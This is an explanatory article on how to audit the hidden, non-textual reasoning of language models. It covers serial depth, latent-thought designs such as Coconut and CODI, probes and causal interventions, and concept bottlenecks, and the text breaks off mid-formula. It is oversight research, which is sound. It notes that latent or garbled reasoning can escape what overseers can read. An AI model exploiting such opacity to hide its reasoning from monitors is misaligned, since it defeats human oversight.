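# Auditing the latent reasoning of neural models: readable steps, factor recovery and limits on information flow

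## What latent reasoning is and what an audit must establish

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a neural network carries out in its hidden states, the lists of numbers it holds while it works, without writing the steps as text. Every large language model does a little of this each time it picks a word. Some newer models do much more, working through a whole chain of intermediate results and printing only the answer. To check such a model for arithmetic mistakes, or to learn whether it is working towards something nobody asked for, an auditor has to examine these numbers because the steps aren't written out.

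An auditor inspects a model to try to establish what it computed and whether a given account of that computation is true. What the auditor can inspect depends on how numbers move through the model, so this section starts with those mechanics.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer an attention block lets every position in the text draw in information from earlier positions, as a weighted sum, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last hidden state by a large matrix, which gives one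 score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*:

$$H_t = \text{Transformer}(E_t), \qquad p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $E_t$ holds the input vectors of the first $t$ tokens, $H_t$ holds their hidden states at the top layer, $h_t$ is the last of these states, and $W$ is the output matrix. The model completes a pass by drawing one token from the distribution.

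Each layer of a network computes its states from those of the layer before. A layer can do many operations in parallel, but a calculation in which each step needs the previous result can run for only as many steps as there are layers, give or take a constant. Frontier models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count more finely. They break the network into elementary operations on at most two numbers and look for the longest path. (Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, since pairs can be added in parallel.) For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they get an upper bound of 11,662 elementary operations in a row on the longest input the model accepts. Many of the operations in each layer only add up numbers,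 so the bound allows less serial reasoning than its size suggests. They also point out that, under conjectures most complexity theorists believe, no shallow circuit can solve some problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves quickly, such as planning a course of action when the outcomes are partly random.

A longer prompt does not lift the limit on how many steps a model can compute in sequence within one pass. Attention lets a later position read hidden states from earlier ones, but only from lower layers, so information moves forward through the text and up through the layers, never back down. When the model produces a token, that token enters the bottom layer as input to the next pass, which can use all the layers again. This is why a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers, extends what the model can work out. A chain of $n$ tokens lets a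 calculation run through up to $n$ passes in sequence.

A written token can carry far less information than a hidden state. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, at 16 bits each, at 40,960 bits. These are capacities, and nobody supposes that a model fills all 40,960 bits with useful thought. But the gap of roughly 2,700 to one is the main reason researchers want to remove the written step, which is also the step an overseer can read.

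### Designs that reason without text

The most direct way to avoid the token bottleneck is to feed the model's hidden state back in without converting it to a token. Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), by Hao and colleagues at Meta, does this by using the last hidden state $h_t$ as the next input vector. A hidden state reused this way is called a latent thought. One special marker switches the model into latent mode, and another switches it back to writing text. Because the latent steps involve no random choice of words, training can trace an error at the end back through every latent thought and adjust them all.

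The harder problem is what to train towards, since nobody knows what a good latent thought contains. Hao and colleagues start with a model that writes its steps and then take the steps away in stages. At stage $k$ the first $k$ written steps disappear, $k \times c$ latent thoughts take their place (with $c$ a fixed number per step), and the model learns to predict whatever text is left. For a question $x$ with written steps $s_1, \dots, s_M$, *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss at that stage as

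$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(s_{k+1}, \dots, s_M \mid h_k, x)\right]$$

where $h_k$ is the latent state that stands in for the first $k$ steps. By the last stage the model writes nothing except the answer. The removed steps $s_1, \dots, s_k$ appear nowhere inside the logarithm. Hao and colleagues make a point of this: the training rewards a latent thought for helping to predict what comes later, and it offers no reward for preserving the text that used to stand there. (*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits* itself describes the stage as compressing the removed steps, which is more than its own formula asks for.) So an auditor cannot assume that the second latent thought is the second written step in another form.

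CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, introduced, feeds hidden states back in much the same way, through a small extra network, but drops the stages. One set of weights learns two tasks at once. As teacher, the model writes out its steps and then the answer. As student, it sees only the question, runs through six latent thoughts and answers. The training loss adds up three terms,

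$$L = w_1 T + w_2 S + w_3 D$$

where the developer sets the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. $T$ and $S$ score the text that the teacher and the student produce. The third, the distillation term $D$, compares their hidden states at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", layer by layer, and penalises the absolute differences. It pulls the student towards the teacher and never the reverse. The idea is that the teacher's state at the colon has absorbed all the written steps, so a student that matches it must have got there by some route of its own. That third term does a lot of the work. Without it, accuracy on GSM8k, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 43.7% to 24.5% for a model built on GPT-2. The team also had to delete the last written step from the teacher's examples, because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from it and its state at the colon would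 hold little reasoning worth matching (accuracy with the last step left in was 31.7%). The latent thoughts themselves have no target to imitate.

Looped transformers add depth inside a single pass. The typical arrangement that Zhu and colleagues describe has a few opening layers, a block that the model runs several times over, and a few closing layers; some versions, starting with the Universal Transformer, decide for themselves when to stop looping. No text comes out between one loop and the next. Looping need not make a model deeper than its predecessors, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note: a block of 60 layers that runs twice is about as deep as an ordinary stack of 120. But the developer can turn up the number of loops without adding any weights. (Rumour has it that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a story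 that Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, takes up.)

A text diffusion model starts from a passage in which most positions are blank or noisy and repeatedly revises the whole passage, rather than writing from left to right. In the version that uses masks, each round updates only the positions the mask selects, so the model can settle the end of a passage before its middle. Whether this counts as latent reasoning depends on what passes between rounds. If readable words do, the model is reasoning in text, though in an unusual order. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) bounded the longest chain of computation in DiffusionGemma that passes through no readable step. The bound was 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, when they treated the states between rounds as unreadable, but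 only 1.1 times when they treated those states as readable.

### One problem, two models

A team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more. Then each current member recruits 2 additional people. How many are on the team? The solver needs two intermediate results, $3 + 5 = 8$ and $8 \times 2 = 16$, and then adds them to get 24.

A model that reasons in text might write "3 + 5 = 8" as its first step. It does the addition in its layers, during the forward pass that produces the "8", and the text doesn't show how. But the result is now a token in the text, and later passes attend to it from the bottom layer onwards. The model then writes "8 × 2 = 16" and uses the 16 in the same way to reach 24. A reader can check both lines, and can also replace the 8 with a 9, let the model continue, and see whether the next line gives 18.

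Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, gave this problem to a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. The model takes in the question, produces six latent thoughts, and then answers. The researchers examined these thoughts with vocabulary projection (also called the logit lens), which applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state and shows which tokens score highest. The projection gave 8 at the third latent thought and 16 at the fifth. Most of the other readings were low-probability tokens with no obvious meaning. The final answer, 24, did not appear in the latent thoughts, which fits CODI's training, since its written examples leave out the last step.

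Similar patterns appear in other problems and other models. Shen and colleagues had already seen latent thoughts that looked meaningless between the meaningful ones in their own models. They guessed that these were placeholders, or that one calculation sometimes needs more than one pass. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) follows a Coconut model through a problem about crosswords and sudokus whose solution is $10 \times 3 = 30$, $5 \times 8 = 40$, $30 + 40 = 70$. The top-ranked words included 3 and 10, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70.

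The projections alone do not establish that the latent model performs the same computation as the text model without writing it out. That may be true for these small models and these sums.

### Four things an audit may claim

An auditor who presents a step as part of an account of a model's reasoning may be claiming that a person can read the step, that it omits nothing that matters, that the model uses it, or that the reading will stay valid after further training. People often confuse these claims, but each can be false even when the others are true.

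A record of a model's latent thoughts can be complete and exact but still unreadable. If an auditor saves every latent thought to disk, the file contains exactly what the model fed back into itself, and a new file saved after more training would be just as exact. But each thought is stored as thousands of decimal numbers, and no one can tell from them whether the model was counting recruits.

A legible step can still leave out something important. In the team problem, the projections show 8 and 16 but not how the model got from one to the other, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that operators such as plus and times rarely appear in the projections. There is some evidence that decoding misses more than operators. Shen and colleagues took the intermediate results they could decode from CODI, such as "20, 7, 27", and trained a fresh GPT-2 to write those numbers as its chain of thought. It scored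 34.0% on GSM8k, and 35.7% when they restored the operators, compared with 43.7% for CODI. They conclude that the latent thoughts carry richer information than the decoded numbers. However, the models were trained differently, so part of the gap may come from the distillation rather than from content that the decoding missed.

A step can be readable and correct without the model using it to reach its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the projections for complete correct solutions and found them in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong (counting numbers from the question as available operands). In these cases, a wrong solution showed up more strongly in the same latent thoughts. An auditor who stopped after finding the correct solution would have described reasoning that did not produce the model's answer.

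A chain of thought that passes on all three counts today may not pass after further training. Its words mean what they seem to mean because the model learned them by imitating human text, but later training rewards correct answers and can change how the model uses those words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that pre-training still shapes the chain of thought more than reasoning training does, but that this may change if developers scale up reasoning training. Sheffield and colleagues explicitly allow for a chain of thought becoming garbled during training, without any change to the architecture and without anyone intending it. Readings of hidden states have the same weakness, perhaps in a worse form. Cywinski and colleagues suspect that their projections worked partly because CODI learns to reason in text alongside its latent reasoning, and that a model trained purely by reinforcement learning,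 without a teacher that reasons in text, might learn representations that the technique cannot read.

### Finding information and showing its use

Of the four claims, use is the one that a good result can most easily seem to prove when it hasn't. If a method can recover the number 8 from a hidden state, then the state contains information about the 8, but later parts of the model may not use it. A network computes many things it never needs, and a number can be present in a state as a by-product of processing the question.

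Projections and linear probes (small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a hidden state) show only that the hidden state contains the information. In a somewhat stronger test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed an operand in the question, say from 3 to 4, and checked whether the decoded step changed to its new correct value. This rules out many coincidences and shows that the latent thought tracks the calculation. It doesn't show that the answer depends on the latent thought, and they say they don't claim this.

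That requires a causal intervention, which means changing the model's state itself. Cywinski and colleagues, who describe the projections as suggestive evidence only, filled 20 problem templates with different numbers and overwrote one latent thought at a time. Replacing the third or fifth thought with an average from other problems that shared the same intermediate values did not change accuracy, but using an average from problems with different intermediate values lowered it noticeably. At the other positions, neither replacement reduced accuracy. They then replaced the fifth thought with one that represented a different second result. The model gave the answer that follows from this false value much more often than after a random replacement, as one would expect if it reads its 16 from that position, but not if the swap had merely confused it.

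The switch did not happen very often, however, because the question was still in view and the model can work out part of the answer from the question alone. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use a state, since it may be compensating by another route. The team tried to close off that route by blurring the numbers in the question, after which the model was almost never correct. Putting the latent thoughts back then recovered about 20% accuracy, against a baseline of 55%. Latent thoughts taken from unrelated problems with the same intermediate values did as well as the originals. For this model and this type of problem, that is fairly good evidence that the model relies on the two intermediate values, and also evidence that it relies on other things.

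A blunter test is to withhold the latent thoughts and see whether the model's answers change. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this with Coconut and CODI models. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers almost never changed, even with no latent thoughts at all, so the models could do without whatever information one might decode from those thoughts. On the arithmetic problems, the answers did change.

### Three approaches

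Developers can make a model's reasoning inspectable by building in readable steps, training the model so that its computation has to pass through quantities a person has named in advance. The strict form is a concept bottleneck, in which one layer consists of human-labelled concepts and later layers use only those concepts. For example, a network solving the team problem might have to fill a slot labelled "members after the first round" before it could go on. A written chain of thought is similar but less strict, because the vocabulary is ordinary language and the model chooses what to write.

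Factor recovery looks for meaningful quantities, called factors, in the hidden states of an existing model. A single state usually mixes several factors, as the latent thoughts above may hold a running total together with other things. The tools include vocabulary projection, linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one thing. Researchers often combine several tools on one model. For example, Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI with projections, probes, an analysis of attention and causal interventions. Factor recovery also raises the mathematical question of identifiability, which is whether the data and the assumptions determine the factors or whether quite different sets of factors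 would fit equally well.

The remaining approach limits how much can happen in hidden states before the model must produce something readable, rather than trying to read those states. The limit can apply to information, by connecting parts of the computation through a deliberately narrow channel, or to the number of sequential steps. For the latter, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no interpretable step. An ordinary transformer that writes out its reasoning has the depth of one pass, however much it writes, while Coconut's depth grows with the number of latent thoughts because each adds another pass. The definition leaves open what counts as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for deciding this from the architecture, the training recipe and the developer's deployment plans, so that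 the depth is known before training starts.

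## Building readable steps into the model

The CODI experiments took so much work because nobody had decided in advance where the model would store the number 8. The researchers had to find the number and then show that the model used it, and another training run might have put it somewhere else. Defenders of readable steps by design want to avoid this search by reserving a slot for the number and leaving no other path to the answer, so that an auditor knows where to look. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a June 2026 technical report from Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, also objects that methods for inspecting a finished model look for a structure that its training never rewarded.

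### Concept bottleneck models

The modern version of the idea comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They split a network into two parts. The first, $g$, takes an input $x$, such as an image, and predicts the values of $k$ concepts that people have named. The second, $f$, takes those values and predicts the output:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

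To convert an ordinary network, they resize one of its layers to $k$ units and add a loss that trains each unit to match its labelled concept. They used this method to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, first predicting ten features radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They also used it to identify birds from 200 species in 11,788 photographs, first predicting 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

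Each training example has an input, its true concept values $c$ and the right output $y$. With $L_Y$ for the error in the output and $L_{C_j}$ for the error in concept $j$, independent training fits the two parts separately:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}); y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $f$ learns from the true concepts, although in use it will receive predicted ones. Sequential training fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way but then trains $f$ on the predictions $\hat{g}(x)$, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts together:

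$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and as it grows, the result approaches that of sequential training.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. The root mean square error was 0.435 grades with independent training and 0.418 with the other two methods, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Accuracy did fall on the bird task, where the ordinary network got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, the independent and sequential models about 24%, and the joint model 19.9%. Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy because it lets the model adjust the concepts slightly to help predict the species.

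The labelled layer also gave better readings than a search after the fact. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to find the same concepts in the ordinary networks, the probes got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3% wrong. On the knees the concept error was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the bottlenecks. (The bird figures flatter the method somewhat. The raw attribute labels were noisy, so the team gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote.)

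The bottleneck models were also more accurate than the ordinary network when the backgrounds changed. The team pasted each species onto its own kind of scenery for training and shuffled the scenery for testing. The ordinary network then got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. Attributes such as wing colour stay the same across sceneries, and many species share each one, so the background was less useful for predicting them than for predicting species.

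Somebody has to supply the labels, which is the obvious cost. They can partly pay for themselves: on the knees, a sequential bottleneck with about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network with all of it. Koh and colleagues work out why for a simple linear case with $d$ input dimensions and $k$ concepts. Write $r$ for the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the output. As the training set grows, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to the ordinary model's is at most

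$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and $r = 0.1$, the ratio is $0.11 / 1.1$, or a tenth. So the design helps most when a few cleanly measured concepts link a large input to a noisy outcome. Medicine has tasks like that, but it is much less clear that open-ended reasoning does.

### Correcting one concept

A person can overwrite a concept value and let $f$ compute the output again. Suppose, with invented weights, that a knee model ends in the sum

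$$\hat{y} = 0.1 + 0.6 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.5 \times \text{spurs}$$

For one X-ray, the model predicts a narrowing of 1 and a spur score of 2, so the grade is $0.1 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.7$. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets the spur score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.7. If the true grade is 1, her correction reduces the error from 0.7 to 0.3. She also knows that the spur contributed exactly 1.0 to the first prediction.

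Koh and colleagues simulated such a radiologist by looking up the true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes.

How much corrections help depends on the training method. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independently trained model did best, although it had done slightly worse than the others without corrections. Its $f$ had been trained on true values, which are what the corrections supply. In a joint model trained on the knees with $\lambda = 0.01$, where wrong concepts added almost nothing to the loss, supplying the true values made the predictions slightly worse. Such a model might output a spur score of 1 for a perfectly clean knee, with an $f$ adjusted to match. If a radiologist then enters the correct 0, $f$ receives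 a number that no longer represents "no spurs" in that model.

### What the design guarantees

A strict bottleneck guarantees that the output depends on the input only through $\hat{c}$. Two X-rays with the same concept values get the same grade, however different they look, and no change to the image can alter the grade unless it alters some concept value first. In terms of information, $I(x; \hat{y}) \le I(x; \hat{c})$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This follows from the wiring and needs no experiment. It settles the question of use that gave so much trouble with the latent thoughts, at least for the layer as a whole: whatever the model uses, it uses by way of these $k$ numbers. (Any single concept may still have no influence, if $f$ gives it no weight.)

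The architecture doesn't guarantee that each number matches its label. Measuring concept accuracy on held-out examples tests this, though Koh and colleagues note that a skewed test set can make a model look accurate when it has learned a spurious cue. The architecture also doesn't ensure that a number carries only the information its label describes. A concept value of 0.83 can encode more than a yes or a no, and a separate body of research studies this leakage. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that rounding each value to 0 or 1 prevents leakage but lowers accuracy somewhat.

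Another gap is that the function $g$ is a deep network, which can do any amount of unlabelled computation before it fills in the slots. A bottleneck therefore gives one readable step between two opaque stretches. In the team problem, an auditor who sees 8 in a slot learns the model's conclusion about the first round but not how the model reached it. Finally, correcting a slot changes only the model's value, so it does not show how a change in the knee would affect the patient. If swelling is a symptom of arthritis, a model may properly use it to predict the grade, but the effect of editing "swelling" does not show whether treating the swelling would help.

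### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A list of 112 attributes captures much of what is needed to describe birds, but nobody has a comparable list for predicting the next word of an arbitrary text. A model with a strict bottleneck loses any information that its list omits. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives this as the usual reason for the drop in accuracy. To reduce this loss, most language-model versions let some unlabelled information through.

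A strict bottleneck still works for the easy case of sorting texts into categories. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT propose concepts for each category, between 208 and 476 per dataset. A small text-comparison model then scored how close each training text was to each concept. This took about 1.6 hours for the largest datasets, whereas asking a language model about every pair would have taken about 267 million queries for one of them. The resulting classifiers scored between 94.1% and 99.3% on four datasets, within about half a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuned models. Crowdsourced raters judged how well a unit's name fitted the texts that activated it most, and gave an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach.

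One step in the recipe puts information about the correct answer into the concept labels. It sets a text's score for a concept to zero whenever ChatGPT proposed that concept for a category other than the text's true one. For example, if "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about the price gets a target of zero for it. The unit then learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall". Accuracy on film reviews was 94.1% with this step and 90.1% without it, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from the correct answers in the labels.

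For text generation, Sun and colleagues gave up the strict bottleneck. In their model, built on Llama 3 8B, a final linear layer reads both the labelled units and a parallel layer of unlabelled ones. The model could therefore route everything through the unlabelled layer and ignore the labelled units. To prevent this, the team trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, and trains that layer so that the classifier can do no better than guess. They tested whether the labelled units still controlled the text by setting one concept's unit to a high value and the others to zero. The text matched the chosen concept in 76% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with only 21% to 69% without this adversarial training. A linear classifier is a reasonable choice of adversary, since the layer that reads these units is also linear. But the labelled concepts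 are now just the categories of each dataset, such as four kinds of news, so nearly everything that determines the wording passes through the unlabelled layer. The text also became less fluent on some datasets. On restaurant reviews, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a separate model finds the text, rose from 6.6 to 13.0.

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies the idea on a very different scale. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) gives its training data as 1.35 trillion tokens, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* counts about 33,000 labelled concepts and 100,000 that the model found by itself. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe the design. The last hidden state $h$ no longer goes straight to the output matrix. Two small networks turn it into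 activations between 0 and 1, $k_i$ for the labelled concepts and $u_j$ for the others, and the model rebuilds a hidden state from them:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each $K_i$ or $U_j$ is a learned vector for one concept. The score of a candidate token $y$ is the dot product of $\bar{h}$ and that token's output vector $w_y$, so concept $i$ contributes exactly $k_i \, (K_i^\top w_y)$ to the score. An auditor can list these contributions and remove concept $i$'s by setting $k_i$ to zero, which leaves the other terms unchanged.

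The training labels apply to chunks of text, not single words. If the model gives a concept the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three words, the chance that it occurs in at least one of them is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$, and the loss compares this figure with the chunk's label. A further loss discourages the unlabelled concepts from duplicating the labelled ones. Guide Labs built an automatic pipeline to label about 11 billion chunks, and asked people to check a sample of 100 concepts. Annotators looked at the words most typical of each concept and judged that they formed a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and were incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the pipeline's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by people scored 3.50. These results are decent evidence for the names, but they concern the labelled texts and not what the model's own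 variables hold.

The guarantee is weaker than the word "bottleneck" suggests. As the technical report describes it, the model adds a third term, a residual $\varepsilon$, which is whatever remains of $h$ after subtracting the two concept sums. But then

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon = h$$

where $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ are the sums over labelled and unlabelled concepts. The output layer receives the original hidden state, and the concepts are an exact way of keeping accounts of it, with no limit on what gets through. Guide Labs requires the report of each prediction to state the residual's share openly, and finds that larger models rely on it less. An auditor can therefore measure how much of a score the labelled concepts explain. In Koh's design there was nothing else to measure.

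The company reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Outside assessments are scarce. A pseudonymous forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model on its own explanations could make it look interpretable while the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This objection largely fails as stated, because a concept that makes a nonzero contribution to the score changes it. The objection is stronger if it is about what the concepts mean, since training may have attached the label "sports" to a variable that also carries something else.

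For latent reasoning, the placement of these concepts matters more than their number. They come after all the layers, just before the model produces the next word. Most of them are topics, tones and similar properties of text. In the team problem, they might show that the model is producing arithmetic, but no concept in the library corresponds to an intermediate total of 8. The layers below can still work through several steps without any of them being labelled. Guide Labs states that its claim covers particular questions about an output, not every part of the network.

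### Programs and text as the only route to the answer

Programs express a chain of calculations better than concepts do. In 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues proposed program-aided language models, in which the model writes code and an ordinary interpreter runs it. For the team problem, the code might be `members = 3 + 5`, then `recruits = members * 2`, then `print(members + recruits)`. The interpreter receives only the program, so the answer depends on the question only through text that a person can read and run again. The interpreter also executes the steps exactly, which a learned $f$ is not guaranteed to do.

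*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to write out its steps got 71.7% of ordinary GSM8k problems right, but only 16.5% on a version with much larger numbers. The wording and structure of the problems hardly change, so most of that loss presumably comes from arithmetic errors, which an interpreter doesn't make.

The model's translation of the problem into code is still hidden, however. A model that misreads the problem may write `print(8 * 2)`, and the interpreter will return 16, but a reader can catch the error in the code. It is harder to check a model that works out the answer in its layers and writes `print(24)`, because the program runs correctly but gives the reader no steps to check. The method also needs problems that somebody can state formally, which excludes most advice, judgement and persuasion.

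Ordinary language covers those, but an ordinary chain of thought isn't a bottleneck. The model can attend to the question as well as the reasoning when it produces its answer, so the answer may not depend on the reasoning. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) prevents this by making the model answer from the reasoning alone. If $x$ is the question, $c$ the written reasoning and $a$ the answer, the usual model predicts $a$ from $p(a \mid x, c)$, while a Markovian one has to use $p(a \mid c)$. ("Markovian" means that what comes next depends only on the present state, which here is the text.) Training can't pass an error signal backwards through a choice of words, so the method uses reinforcement learning. The model samples several chains in parallel, and training favours those that make the right answer more probable than a frozen baseline's chain does.

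The trained models kept accuracy competitive with models that could still see the question. When the researchers corrupted the reasoning, the probability of the right answer fell further in the Markovian models, as expected, because a model that can reread the question can recover. A more informative test was whether other models could use the text. Chains from Llama 3.1 8B helped Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2 with GSM8k problems. The researchers argue that GPT-2 is too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden code, so the chains must convey their reasoning in plain language. That seems right for the information GPT-2 can use, but the same words could also carry information that only Llama picks up.

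Markovian training shares the main weakness of programs. The model still reads the question while it writes the chain, so it can reach a conclusion in its hidden states and then write it down. A chain consisting only of "the total is 24" would maximize $p(a \mid c)$.

### Supervising latent thoughts

Step supervision keeps latent thoughts but trains them so that a second network can turn them back into text. Wei and colleagues developed it after finding that a Coconut model became unstable as they added latent thoughts. Accuracy generally rose from one latent thought to four, then collapsed to 12.5% with five. Vocabulary projections of the failed model showed almost only numbers, and the plus and times signs had disappeared. The latent thoughts had also become nearly identical and drifted away from the region where the model's token vectors lie. The team attributes the collapse to the training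 signal, which doesn't specify what each latent thought should contain.

Their remedy is a decoder with the same architecture as the model. It receives the latent thought $z_k$, without the question, and learns to write $s_k$, the $k$-th of the $K$ steps in the worked solution. With $p_\phi$ for the probability that the decoder gives to a step, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\big[\log p_\phi(s_1 \mid z_1) + \dots + \log p_\phi(s_K \mid z_K)\big]$$

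The full loss is the usual loss on the answer plus a weighted copy of this term. Gradients from errors in the decoder's text flow back into $z_k$, so the first latent thought in the team problem has to hold enough information for the decoder to write "3 + 5 = 8". After training, a developer can remove the decoder and run the model as fast as before, or an auditor can keep it to read the steps.

Wei and colleagues report these accuracies on GSM8k problems, in percent:

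| Model and latent method | Steps written out | Latent thoughts | Latent thoughts with step supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 42.7 | 36.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 58.4 | 33.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 71.7 | 61.1 | 64.1 |

Supervision helped in every row, and training stayed stable with eight latent thoughts. The gains were large for Coconut and modest for CODI, which already learns from a teacher that writes its steps. A latent model beat written steps only on GPT-2. At 8B, the latent model was still more than seven points behind written steps on these problems, although it did slightly better on average over three other arithmetic sets.

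The decoder is attractive for an audit, but its guarantee is narrower than a bottleneck's. It shows only that $z_k$ contains enough information for the decoder to produce the step. Because the decoder is itself a language model, it can do arithmetic. If a latent thought held only the 3, the 5 and an instruction to add, the decoder could compute the 8, and the auditor would read a result that the model had not yet computed. The loss also does not require the model's answer to depend on the part of $z_k$ that the decoder reads.

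*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) examines why supervision helps. The researchers trained GPT-2 on the same kind of problems, at first with no supervision except the final answer. Two versions trained this way scored 9.8% and 18.3%, compared with 18.7% for a model with no reasoning steps and 43.1% for one that wrote its steps out, so the latent thoughts were useless. The researchers then measured how strongly the error signal reached each latent thought. Most of it went to the first, and the later ones received so little that they hardly learned.

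They distinguish two kinds of supervision. Trajectory supervision rewards the latent thoughts so far for predicting the written steps still to come, as Coconut's staged training does. Space supervision rewards each latent thought for encoding its own step. In the team problem, trajectory supervision makes the first latent thought useful for predicting "8 × 2 = 16", while space supervision makes it encode "3 + 5 = 8". For steps $S_1, \dots, S_T$ and latent thoughts $L_1, \dots, L_T$, trajectory supervision raises the mutual information $I(L_{\le k}; S_{k+1})$ and space supervision raises $I(L_t; S_t)$.

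Trajectory supervision alone brought accuracy to 31.2% when the optimiser was reset at each stage, but only 24.7% without the reset. Optimisers keep a running average of past adjustments, and the old average interfered with training when a new latent thought replaced a written step.

The effect of adding space supervision depended on its form. Pulling each latent thought towards the average of its step's token vectors lowered accuracy to 23.2%, partly because the average is a poor summary of the step. Even a model that received the true averages reached only 41.2%, less than with written steps. A decoder like the one in SIM-CoT did much better, at 34.9% with one vector per step and 39.1% with two. It requires only that the step be recoverable and leaves the model free to arrange the rest of the vector. But rewarding latent thoughts for being readable did not make them useful by itself, as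 the model with the decoder scored 18.2% without trajectory supervision.

To compare the models, Chen and colleagues froze them and trained a fresh decoder $q_\phi$ on each one's latent thoughts. Since

$$I(L_t; S_t) = H(S_t) - H(S_t \mid L_t), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\phi(S_t \mid L_t)\big] \ge H(S_t \mid L_t)$$

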